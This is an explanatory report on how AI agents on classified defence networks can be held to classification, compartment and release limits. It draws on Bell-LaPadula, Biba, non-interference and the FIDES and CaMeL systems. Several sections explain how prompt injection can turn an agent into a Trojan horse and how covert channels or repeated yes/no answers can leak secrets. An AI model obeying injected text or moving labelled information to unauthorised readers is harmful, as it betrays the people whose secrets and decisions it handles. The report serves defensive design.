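# Privilege Boundaries for AI Agents Across Classified Network Domains

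## Classification levels, separate networks and the agents now running on them

A privilege boundary is a limit on what a user or program may read, change or send within a computer system. Armed forces and intelligence agencies draw their most important boundaries around classified information, which they keep on networks separate from the public internet and from one another. Since December 2025 the United States has offered commercial AI models to its whole defence workforce, and many of those people now use the models as agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it search, read, write and send information as well as answer questions. The rules on classified information are designed for a human reader who holds a clearance and is accountable for what happens to the document. An agent reads on someone else's behalf, covers far more material than a person would,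 and combines what it finds. Most of the public rules and evidence are American.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines the American classification levels. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, confirms that the order still does so. The order sorts information by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for confidential information, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level where there is significant doubt about which applies. Ranked levels are much older than the 2009 order, and in the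 1970s computer scientists turned them into formal rules for reading and writing across levels, the best known being the Bell-LaPadula model.

The originating agency has to show which portions of a document are classified and at what level. In practice, each paragraph opens with a letter code such as (U), (S) or (TS). A secret report may therefore consist mostly of unclassified paragraphs.

The order sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible (usually called a clearance), the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need to know, meaning that their duties require the information. A top secret clearance therefore does not entitle an analyst of Mediterranean shipping to read top secret files on Korean missiles. Need to know is the hardest condition to implement in software because it depends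 on a judgement about someone's current work, which changes from week to week.

These access requirements apply to people, and a program cannot sign a nondisclosure agreement. The order covers computers separately, as "automated information systems" that must prevent access by unauthorised persons. On a plain reading, an agent is part of such a system, and the access test applies to whoever sees its output. This reading works well enough for a search engine, but less well for a program that chooses its own sources and can write to other people.

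Some information is also kept in compartments, which are named bodies of information open only to people specifically admitted to them, whatever their clearance. Intelligence agencies use compartments mainly to protect sources and methods, and they call the material sensitive compartmented information. Special access programmes work in a similar way, often for weapons under development. The executive order lets only a few senior officials create a special access programme. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level would not protect it. The number of people admitted must stay reasonably small, and the agency head must review each programme every year.

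Nationality also limits who can see classified information. American documents carry markings such as NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals, or REL TO followed by a list of countries. An agency that holds another agency's classified information may pass it to a foreign government only with the originating agency's consent or under a statute, a directive or the President's direction. The originating agency can also reserve the right to approve further sharing inside the US government. Information from an ally keeps its original marking or receives an American one that protects it at least as well. A label can therefore combine a classification level, compartments and release limits, so two documents marked secret can have different lawful readers.

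Controlled unclassified information (CUI) sits below the classified levels. It is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, including personnel records and much of the technical data on weapons. The glossary in the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* distinguishes CUI Basic, which agencies handle under one uniform set of controls, from CUI Specified, for which the underlying law sets its own controls.

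Two provisions of the order bear directly on software that writes summaries. The first requires anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information to carry the relevant markings into the new document, to be identifiable by name or personal identifier, and to receive training at least every two years. The second allows a compilation of individually unclassified items to be classified if it reveals a connection that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals.

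### Three networks and a scale for the cloud

The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, keeps information at different classification levels on different networks. NIPRNet carries everyday unclassified work, including CUI, and connects to the internet through controlled gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to secret. Much operational planning and command happens there. *Pentagon’s secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen* (Demarest, 2022) quotes Christopher Barnhurst, then deputy director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, as saying that the "fight" is fought on SIPRNet. JWICS carries top secret and compartmented intelligence. Each network is a separate security domain, which is a system run at one security level under one policy and one authority. Data should pass between domains only through approved links called cross-domain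 solutions.

Separate networks keep a program on NIPRNet away from files on SIPRNet, but they do much less to control access within a network. Everyone on JWICS has a high clearance, but compartments, need-to-know rules and release limits still restrict what each person can see. An agent installed there is on the same network as a great deal of material that its user is not allowed to see.

The Defense Information Systems Agency grades cloud hosting on a separate scale of impact levels (IL). Level 5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. The same article says only that level 7 supports "highly restricted data", and the Washington Examiner's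 *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* calls it unspecified. Level 7 presumably includes top secret, because Andrew Mapes, the department's acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, has mentioned levels 5, 6 and 7 in connection with a plan to offer models at all classification levels.

### One request, followed through

When an analyst on a classified network types "summarise this week's reporting on port X", a program passes the request to a language model with a description of the available tools. The model only produces text; the program holds the tools and credentials and does everything else. The model produces either an answer or a short piece of structured text that specifies a tool call, such as a search for "port X" over the past seven days. The program runs the search and adds the results to the context window, which is the text the model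 can process at one time. The model then produces its next step from this longer text, and the loop continues until there is a final answer or the program stops it.

The first privilege question is whose access the agent uses when it searches. If it searches under the analyst's identity, the results should match what the analyst could have found by hand. If it uses its own account and serves a hundred analysts, that account needs the combined access of all hundred, and a filter must then limit the results to what this particular analyst may see. Need to know remains a problem even when that filter works. An analyst with the right clearance might leave a colleague's sensitive file unopened because it is irrelevant to the task, whereas an agent tends to open whatever the search returns.

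Next, the agent reads documents with different labels into its context window, where a secret paragraph, a paragraph releasable to Britain and an unclassified shipping register become one run of text. A language model does not ordinarily prevent a fact from the secret paragraph from appearing in a sentence that is supposed to be based on the shipping register. A document can also affect what the agent does. If the model wrongly treats wording in the document as instructions (the attack known as prompt injection), whoever wrote it gains some influence over a program that has the analyst's access.

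A summary drafted by a program needs a classification marking. Suppose one report mentions a tanker's arrival, another a change of guards at a berth, and a third the cancelled leave of a naval crew. A summary that combines them may indicate a shipment that none of the three mentions. The compilation rule covers such cases. The program can mark the draft as highly as the most restricted thing it read, but then many people who could use the summary will never get it. A lower marking requires a judgement about what the text reveals, and someone must be accountable for that judgement.

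The agent then sends the summary, but permission to read a report does not include permission to distribute it. Each recipient on the distribution list has their own clearance, compartments and nationality. If even one is a British liaison officer, the release markings must allow sharing with the UK. If a recipient is on another network, the summary must also pass through a cross-domain solution.

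The program may also log the whole context window or save notes for the agent's next run, and these records are as sensitive as the documents that went into them. If a second analyst with narrower access later uses the same agent, the saved notes can expose material that the search filter would have withheld.

Few agents do all of this. An agent that can only read files the user uploads and returns a draft to the same user raises far fewer of these questions than an agent with its own search account and an outbox. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to risk unless we also know what they can reach.

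### GenAI.mil and the agents on the unclassified side

The best-documented deployment is GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Department of Defense opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It began with a government version of Google's Gemini. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets people without programming skills build agents by describing what they want. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement, presents it as a tool for unclassified work. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* says that the agents can carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared with a team. Its examples include turning CUI images into memos.

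Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) gives the most exact public figures, which came from a Pentagon official. By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, users had built more than 103,000 agents and logged more than 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person's use of one agent. At the reported rate of about 180,000 sessions a week, the average agent ran fewer than twice a week. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, a large share of the rest must have sat idle. An idle agent may still pose a risk, because it may keep whatever data and sharing settings its builder gave it.

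Later counts of agents are less precise. In April, Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon official, gave a round figure of 100,000 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department said "hundreds of thousands" in May, as did its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in a June notice (CDAO, 2026). In July, Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, put the number of custom agents at "more than 100,000". The two phrases are compatible, and the official statements may include more than custom agents. User counts are clearer. The June notice gave 1.6 million users to date, and by September the portal had more than two million in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

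On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok to the portal, both authorised at impact level 5, like Gemini. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists features that save work for reuse: custom versions of ChatGPT, and "playbooks" and lasting project folders in Grok. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models. That closes one route by which defence information could leave the department, but it does not affect which information people inside the department can see.

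Much of the agents' work is ordinary staff work. Breaking Defense reports that they draft after-action reports and staff estimates of what an operation would require, and that a human user is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. The same official cited the level 5 authorisation as proof of rigorous security controls and spoke of "clear operational boundaries", but did not say what they are.

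Those boundaries seem tight for at least some users. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said in September, "I can't build agents". The official added that GenAI.mil offered no programming interface and could not work inside an email inbox. This seems inconsistent with the portal's 100,000 agents and with the agent-building training that a GenAI.mil team gave sailors at Pearl Harbor in July. The official probably meant programs that connect to other systems and act in them, which Agent Designer does not provide. If so, most agents on the portal only draft material, and few yet send anything. The official considered this a defect, saying that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home did the work of four hours on government systems.

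GenAI.mil is still gaining new data. In June the CDAO began moving in the data behind GAMECHANGER, its search tool for defence policy. Policy documents pose relatively little risk, but each new source gives an agent more material to combine. Under the compilation rule, a summary of unclassified material can itself be classified, and the network is not authorised to hold classified information.

### What is known of classified use

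The public record is much thinner here. On 1 May 2026 the department, writing as the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its level 6 and level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. One stated purpose is to streamline "data synthesis", which means combining information from many places. This activity puts the most strain on compartments and the compilation rule. Federal News Network reported at the time that it was unclear how the department would use the tools or when they would become available.

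Commercial models were on classified systems before then, and Anthropic was the first company to deploy there. It lost its place after insisting on contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department demanded availability for all lawful purposes. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Vincent reports that Michael said users of Maven, Palantir's data and targeting system, now had ChatGPT and Grok. The Army's own system, CamoGPT, can process classified information on SIPRNet, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* from the Special Operations Association of America (SOAA), an advocacy group.

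These accounts show that language models are in use on secret networks, but not how many run as agents. Some may only answer questions about documents that people paste in, with no search account and no way to send messages. The published agent counts come from GenAI.mil, and Edwards reported that its move to higher classification levels was still only planned in July.

Other projects show what commanders want agents to do. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would speed up the choice of targets. Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" a complete cyber protection team of agents, with roles including network analysts and analytic support, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A human analyst on such a team has a clearance, a list of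 compartments and a supervisor who can say what the job requires, and whoever builds the agent version has to decide what will replace each one.

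## The Bell-LaPadula rules for reading and writing across levels

Anyone who builds an agent for a classified network has to decide what it may read and where it may write. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the standard rules for that decision at the MITRE Corporation, for a US Air Force project on computers that people with different clearances could share. The work began in 1972, according to an abstract on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, and led to a design for a secure version of Multics. A university lecture, *Policies and Channels*, calls the Bell-LaPadula model probably the most influential effort in the history of computer security.

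### Labels and dominance

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) divides a computer into objects, which hold information, and subjects, which act on it. A file is an object, and a running program is a subject that acts on behalf of the user who started it. Every subject and object has a label made up of a level *l*, such as secret, and a set *C* of need-to-know categories. The categories naturally represent compartments, but they can also represent a marking such as NOFORN, treated as a category that every American user holds.

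One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its set contains all the other's compartments:

(l1, C1) dominates (l2, C2) if l1 ≥ l2 and C1 ⊇ C2.

The label (top secret, {SHIPS}) dominates (secret, {SHIPS}), and every label dominates (unclassified, { }). Some pairs cannot be compared. In an example Bellovin (2005) poses to students, neither secret with a submarine compartment nor top secret with an aircraft compartment is higher than the other.

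Any two labels, even ones that cannot be compared, have a lowest label that dominates both. It takes the higher of the two levels and all the compartments from either set. The two labels also have a highest label that both dominate, and mathematicians call an ordering with these two properties a lattice. The lowest label that dominates both is the natural one for a document that combines material from two sources. Four levels and 20 compartments give more than four million possible labels, too many for any agency to build a network for each.

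### No reading up, no writing down

The first rule, simple security, lets a subject read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's. People usually call this "no read up". It applies the rule for paper documents to computers.

The second rule is the star property, or "no write down". The 1973 report does not yet contain it, but it describes the problem. A program that can add text to a low-level file might add something more highly classified, and a person with a low clearance could then read it. The version in Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, depends on a subject's current level, which may be lower than its clearance but never higher. (A "level" here includes the compartments.) There are three cases:

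- To read an object, the subject's current level must dominate the object's label.
- To append to an object without seeing its contents, the object's label must dominate the subject's current level.
- To both read and alter an object, the two must be equal.

Since the clearance dominates the current level, any program that obeys the star property also obeys simple security. A later version of the model adds a third requirement, the discretionary rule, which says that a table of permissions must list the access. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, describes that table as the model's version of informal need to know. Someone still has to judge what access a person's duties require, and the model only records that judgement.

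The current level began partly as a way to save work. It lets the system check each newly requested file with one comparison, instead of comparing it with every file the program already has open. It also gives users a choice of level. *History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems* (Hernandez and Nielson, 2010) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user may log in below their clearance and then stays at that level until the next login.

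### Four documents and two users

Suppose a computer holds a shipping register (unclassified, { }), a port report (secret, {SHIPS}), a radar study (secret, {RADAR}) and a source file (top secret, {SHIPS}). Ana's clearance is (top secret, {SHIPS}) and Ben's is (secret, {SHIPS, RADAR}). Neither clearance dominates the other, and the same is true of the labels on the radar study and the source file. The table covers the case where the permission table allows everything, so only the labels matter.

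| User and current level | Shipping register | Port report | Radar study | Source file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at (top secret, {SHIPS}) | read | read | nothing | read and alter |
| Ana at (secret, {SHIPS}) | read | read and alter | nothing | append only |
| Ben at (secret, {SHIPS, RADAR}) | read | read | read | nothing |
| Ben at (secret, {SHIPS}) | read | read and alter | nothing | append only |

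Ana has to log in below her clearance to edit the port report, and while logged in that way she cannot read the source file. At his full clearance, Ben can read three of the four documents but cannot write to any of them. To write anything, he would have to create a new document labelled (secret, {SHIPS, RADAR}), which Ana could not read. When Ben logs in at the lower setting, he can add text to a top secret file that he is not allowed to read. The rules allow this because they protect only secrecy, and the added text moves information upwards.

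Suppose an agent serves both users through an account that can read all four documents. If it reads them all, its summary must be labeled at least (top secret, {SHIPS, RADAR}). Neither user may read the summary, because Ana lacks a required compartment and Ben isn't cleared for top secret.

### Why writing down is forbidden even to cleared users

Bell set out the reasoning for the star property in 1974. A subject that can read a higher object while writing to a lower one might copy information from the first into the second. The lower object would then contain more sensitive material than its label indicates. Because the system uses labels to decide access, it could no longer control who sees that information. It must therefore refuse the combination of accesses, whether or not the subject would have copied anything.

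There is no equivalent rule for paper. An officer with a secret folder and an unclassified folder on the same desk is trusted not to copy from one to the other. Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*, explain that a computer needs the rule because the operating system controls which files a program opens but cannot see how information moves inside the program afterwards. A loyal user may still run a program that has a bug or that somebody has tampered with. The second kind is usually called a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while also misusing the access of whoever runs it.

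An agent is a subject in this sense. It runs with a user's access, and the operating system cannot track information inside its context window. A prompt injection can turn it into a Trojan horse halfway through a task, without anyone changing its code. The star property does not depend on detecting the injection. If the agent's current level is secret, it cannot write to an unclassified file or mailbox, whatever text it has read. The same rule also stops it from sending a summary that really is unclassified. Builders can reduce this limitation by tracking labels inside the agent, or by choosing a current level that suits the product. For example, an agent that has to write a secret report starts at secret and never opens the top secret files.

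The 1974 rules need care when applied to an agent, because they cover the files a program currently has open. A subject may change its current level as long as its open files still satisfy the conditions, so an agent could read a secret file, close it, drop to unclassified and write out what remains in its context window. The system can prevent this by treating the context window as a labelled object. Hernandez and Nielson propose something similar for distributed systems, a history label equal to the lowest label that dominates everything the subject has read so far. Because such a label can only rise, a long-running agent would move towards the top of the lattice until someone cleared its memory and restarted it.

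### Trusted subjects

A program that releases one paragraph of a secret report into an unclassified file must write to a lower level, so it cannot do its job and obey the star property. Bell's 1974 revision exempts such programs as "trusted subjects", and Bell later traced the idea to difficulties with MITRE's prototype of a secure UNIX system. The exemption requires someone to demonstrate that the program will not mix information in the way the star property is meant to prevent. A trusted subject must still obey simple security.

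A demonstration is feasible for a short program with a fixed function. Cristiá and Rossi proved automatically that every operation in their version of the model preserves both simple security and the star property. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a language model, whose output depends on whatever text it reads. Under Bell's condition, an agent should therefore be an untrusted subject, and a small separate program or a person should make any release to a lower level. In practice, it is tempting to trust the agent and exempt it from the star property, because an untrusted agent is less useful. Each such exemption makes the system's security depend on that agent's good behaviour.

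### System Z and the argument about changing labels

The rules compare labels, so they protect very little if labels can change freely. The tranquillity principle restricts such changes. Bell distinguishes a strong form, in which an object's level never changes after the system starts, from a weak form, in which it changes only when an authorised subject explicitly requests it.

In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged the Basic Security Theorem, which some people cited as a reason to trust systems built on the Bell-LaPadula model. The theorem holds that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no step introduces or keeps an access that breaks the rules. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean replaced the star property with a rule that lets programs copy secret information into unclassified files, and proved the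 same theorem for the altered model. Because the theorem also holds for a system that leaks secrets, it is not evidence that the original rules are the right ones.

In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) went further and imagined a computer called System Z. Whenever anyone requests access to anything, System Z downgrades every subject and object to the lowest level, records the permission and grants the request. Nobody is then reading up or writing down, because everything has the same label. Every state meets the definition of a secure state, even though everyone can read everything. McLean concluded that a definition of security has to restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves.

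Requiring tranquillity, meaning that security levels never change, would rule out System Z, and McLean anticipated this objection. The 1976 statement of the model does not include tranquillity, and one of its example rules changes an object's level. McLean also thought that a system that never allowed such changes would be too restrictive to use.

Bell answered in 1988 that the model was a tool for analysing designs, as Newton's theory of gravity is a tool for analysing planets. It covered three chosen properties and was never meant to capture everything people mean by security. A designer who dislikes System Z can add tranquillity as a fourth property. Bell also gave a case in which a mass downgrade is right. Forward observers, soldiers who work close to the enemy, may carry a computer that overwrites every file when capture is imminent and then marks the empty files unclassified.

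Bell is right that System Z does not reveal an error in the mathematics, but the forward observers' computer also supports McLean's practical point. The model represents only the change of labels, not the overwriting, so wiping the files and exposing them look the same in it. Most of the protection comes from the controls on relabelling. An agent that can relabel files can access any of them without breaking the read or write rules.

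### Covert channels and non-interference

A covert channel passes information through a feature of a system that nobody designed for communication. Suppose a secret program and an unclassified program share a disk. The secret program fills the disk to signal a 1 and frees space to signal a 0. The unclassified program tries to save a file each second and notes whether it succeeds. This moves information down one bit at a time, even though the secret program never writes to an unclassified file. Programs can also signal through timing if one can slow another by keeping the processor busy.

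Some leaks of this kind can be closed by labelling more things. In a 1974 report, Bell considered a file whose name is itself secret. The name is stored in the directory, so anyone who can read the directory learns it. Directories therefore need labels too, and Bell required every file or directory to have a label at least as high as that of the directory containing it. Leaks through disk space and processor time are harder to close because programs constantly share these resources.

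Networks add another problem because reading over them usually involves sending. On a single computer, the operating system can open an unclassified file for a secret program without revealing the request to anyone. An agent on a secret system that searches an unclassified website has to send its search terms down to that website. If the terms name a particular berth and week, the website's operator learns something, even though the user thinks of the search as reading. There is also no central controller to detect this. Hernandez and Nielson point out that in a distributed system no location has information about what the others are doing, whereas the original model relies on an operating system that monitors every access.

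Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stronger definition in 1982, called non-interference. It sets aside the list of files and accesses and asks whether anything a high-level user does can change what a low-level user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs to the system from all its users, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with the high-level users' inputs deleted. The system satisfies non-interference if, for every *w*,

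low(*w*) = low(purge(*w*)),

where low(*w*) is everything the low-level users see after that sequence. The shared disk fails this test: with the secret program's actions deleted, the unclassified program's attempts to save would all succeed. System Z fails as well, since low-level users end up reading what high-level users wrote.

Cristiá and Rossi report that researchers have regarded non-interference as the better definition since about the start of this century. It is also much harder to satisfy, because almost any shared resource violates it, as does any deliberate release of information to a lower level, which agencies need every day. The original definition also assumes a machine that always gives the same response to the same inputs. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a test would have to compare probabilities instead of single outputs. For agents, non-interference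 is more useful as a way to look for leaks than as a standard that a whole system could meet.

### Integrity and Biba's mirror-image rules

Ben's ability to append to a file he cannot read points to another gap in the Bell-LaPadula rules, which protect information from disclosure but not from corruption. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed corruption in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). A single label would not be enough for one of its examples, a database of transport routes between American states. Many people need to read the database, so it should have a low secrecy label, but very few should be able to change it because military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency.

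Biba's solution was to add a second set of labels for integrity, based on the damage that sabotage could do. In the strict version, a subject may read an object only if the object's integrity label dominates the subject's. It may modify an object or invoke another subject only if its own integrity label dominates the other's. The read and write rules reverse the secrecy rules by forbidding subjects to read down or write up.

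Prompt injection is an integrity problem in Biba's terms. The Bell-LaPadula rules let a top secret agent read an unclassified web page, which may contain instructions from a stranger. The star property stops the agent from sending secrets down to that stranger, but not from deleting top secret files or putting false statements into an assessment. Strict integrity would prevent this by barring any agent with the right to change important files from reading web pages and unvetted messages. That would also rule out much of the work people want agents to do.

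Biba describes two looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its integrity label drops to the lowest label among the things it has read. An agent that opened a stranger's web page would lose the right to alter the assessment. Biba found this policy awkward to program for, because a subject can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by starting again. Restarting is easier for an agent than it was for a 1970s program, so the policy may be worth reconsidering. Under the ring policy, a subject may read anything and keep its label, but the program itself has to check what it reads. An agent that browses freely and still has write access works in roughly this way, except that a language model does the checking and may be fooled.

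### Why agencies built separate networks instead

The Air Force programme planned to enforce the secrecy rules with a security kernel, a small core of hardware and software that checks every access. Other programs cannot alter the kernel, and its builders can prove it correct. The first ran on a PDP-11/45 minicomputer, and Biba's report describes plans for a larger one based on Multics. Commercial products followed in the 1980s, and the government graded them on a scale whose top grade, A1, required a formally verified design.

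Few organisations bought multilevel security (MLS) systems. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) concludes that they rarely gave military and intelligence customers the security they wanted. High development costs and a small number of users also kept MLS features out of commercial products. The rules themselves probably made this worse. Ordinary software reads settings from one place and writes temporary files to another, and it fails when the two have different labels. Vendors could rewrite the software, which was expensive, or make it a trusted subject, which weakened the protection.

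A separate network for each level avoids most of this. Everyone with access to the network has a clearance for the highest level on it, an arrangement called system high. The computers can then run ordinary commercial software, because they do not have to keep users with only a secret clearance away from top secret files. Separate cables and machines enforce the rules between levels, except at the few places where a cross-domain product connects two networks. An official who has to accept the risk can also understand physical separation more easily than a proof about a kernel. The drawbacks are duplicated equipment and slow movement of information between levels.

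Some multilevel operating systems are still in use. SELinux, a security extension for Linux, can enforce Bell-LaPadula labels, and some cross-domain products run on systems of this type. But most users work on system-high networks, and so would most agents. Within such a network, the applications and databases have to keep Ana's agent away from Ben's radar study, and they do not necessarily apply the star property.

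## Tracking classification labels through a language-model agent

An agent on a system-high network reads documents with different labels, and anything new it writes needs its own label. In ordinary software, information-flow control can often work out that label by following each value through the code. If a program adds two numbers from a secret file and also prints today's date, only the sum is secret. A language model, by contrast, processes its whole context window together, so any part of the output may depend on any part of the input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that we can currently assume only that a model's output carries every label in its input. Labeling smaller pieces of the context separately is also hard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the boundaries between tokens (the word fragments a model processes) do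 not show which stretches of text should share a label.

### The join rule and label creep

The safe rule gives the output the join of all the labels in the context, which is the lowest label that dominates every one of them. Suppose an agent reads a report marked SECRET//A, where A is a compartment, and then a report marked TOP SECRET//B. Their join is:

(secret, {A}) ⊔ (top secret, {B}) = (top secret, {A, B}).

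From then on, the rule against writing down stops the agent from writing to a file at either source's label, because someone cleared for only one report lacks the other's compartment. Even a sentence the agent takes entirely from the secret report gets the higher label. Like Hernandez and Nielson's history label, this label can only rise, and researchers call the steady rise label creep.

Some systems attach a list of permitted readers to each document instead of a level and compartments. The join is then the intersection of the lists. In the earlier example, Ben's radar study and Ana's source file have no reader in common, so a summary of both would have an empty list. The two kinds of label give the same answer, because a clearance dominates the join exactly when it dominates both original labels. Reader lists can also record nationality and need to know, but someone has to update them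 whenever a person changes jobs.

*Kairos* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions, estimates that the safe rule would hold up nearly every action after an agent first read something untrusted. The system avoids this by checking for sensitive values that reappear. It can't track a value once the agent transforms it, so it is a poor fit for an agent that writes summaries.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured label creep in a simulator with two labels, high and low, and no language model. Most of their experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, which five agents shared in the basic set-up. An agent's label rose when it called a sensitive tool or handled sensitive material, and it never fell. The researchers calculated the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or ran under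 it.

Direct links between agents kept this share down. With four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points compared with the best possible layout. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also helped, as did dividing the task among more agents, although the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. These results suggest using a separate agent for each compartment of a classified network, with as few exchanges between them as the task allows. Even the best layout did not prevent label creep, and the simulator may underestimate the problem because it assumes that handing control to another agent carries no label unless data goes with it.

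### Hidden variables in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Every message, tool result and stored value has a label, and the program running the agent keeps the join of all the labels in the conversation. FIDES keeps material with a higher label out of the main model's context until the model needs it.

Suppose an agent working at (secret, {A}) runs a search that returns both reports from the example above. The program compares each report's label with the conversation's, then puts the secret report into the context and the top secret report into a variable. The model sees the variable's name but not its contents, so the conversation's label does not rise. The model can still pass the variable to a tool, for example to file the report in a top secret folder. Before the tool runs, the program checks the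 label of the variable's contents against the tool's policy.

If the model needs information from the hidden report, it can open the variable, which permanently raises the conversation's label. It can instead send a question to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label also records whether the answer's type is yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text. A policy can then let the main model use a yes-or-no answer where it would forbid free text.

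FIDES can also label each field of a tool result. A builder could use the portion markings in a classified report as these labels and hide only the secret paragraphs from an agent working on an unclassified product.

Constrained answers work better against prompt injection than against disclosure. A malicious instruction is hard to fit into a yes or a no, but a single yes can reveal that an agency has a source in a port authority. Repeated questions reveal more, since *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Twenty answers could in principle pick one name out of a million. An agency that allowed such answers to move to a lower label would have to limit which questions could be asked and how many.

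Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and planted prompt injections. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the injections succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent by the researchers' count. The checks also blocked legitimate work, as shown by the completion rates without attacks for o1, a stronger reasoning model.

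| Agent using o1 | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks. On a simple average of the four settings, the basic agent completed 44% with the checks in place, and FIDES completed about 61% under the same checks. Hiding data therefore recovered about 17 of the 40 percentage points lost.

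The count of zero successful attacks excludes injections that only change what the agent writes. In one such injection, planted text made the agent recommend a place as "incredibly gorgeous". FIDES labels such text as untrusted but does not stop it. Excluding these injections is reasonable for a travel assistant, but an adversary may be able to achieve its goal just by changing the wording of an intelligence summary.

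The tests also reveal little about protecting secrets. They hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and they did not use constrained answers. For most tools that send messages, the policy allowed a message to reach an unauthorised reader if no untrusted text had influenced the decision to send it, on the assumption that the user must then have intended the disclosure. This rule would be unacceptable on a classified network, because an analyst's request does not give the recipient a clearance. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that requires both a trusted decision and authorised readers, but they applied it to only one tool, which adds people to calendar events.

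The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that moves directly from a confidential source to a place where an unauthorised person can see it. It does not cover implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of action reveals something. For example, an agent might read a secret report on a ship's readiness and then send one of two unclassified files, depending on what the report says. Both files have the correct label, but a recipient who knows the pattern learns whether the ship is ready. Non-interference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent to write anything at a low level after reading something at a higher one.

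The guarantee also assumes correct labels, trustworthy tools and a trusted user. By default, FIDES labels the user's request as public. On a classified network the request itself may be secret, so the program would have to label it before the agent acted.

### Planned programs in CaMeL

A FIDES model can open a hidden variable at any point and change its plan. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes that option. One model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any documents. The program might find the latest port report, look up Ben's address and send him the report. An interpreter then runs the program. When a step requires reading text, for example to extract a date, a second model without tools reads it.

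Each value in the program has a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that CaMeL calls these records capabilities and checks them against a separate policy for each tool. Before sending the port report, the interpreter would check that Ben is permitted to read it. If the same program reads a top secret file for an unrelated step, the port report keeps its own record. This reduces label creep more than a single label for the whole conversation can. But the first model cannot revise the program in response to what the documents contain. CaMeL therefore handles some work badly, such as tracing a ship from port to port, where an analyst chooses each search after reading the previous report.

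Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off and only 4 to 6 with them on. It wrote the program in advance in both cases, so the policies caused most of the drop. All four models resisted all 105 standard attacks even with the policies off, which suggests that these attacks are now too weak to show how much protection the policies add.

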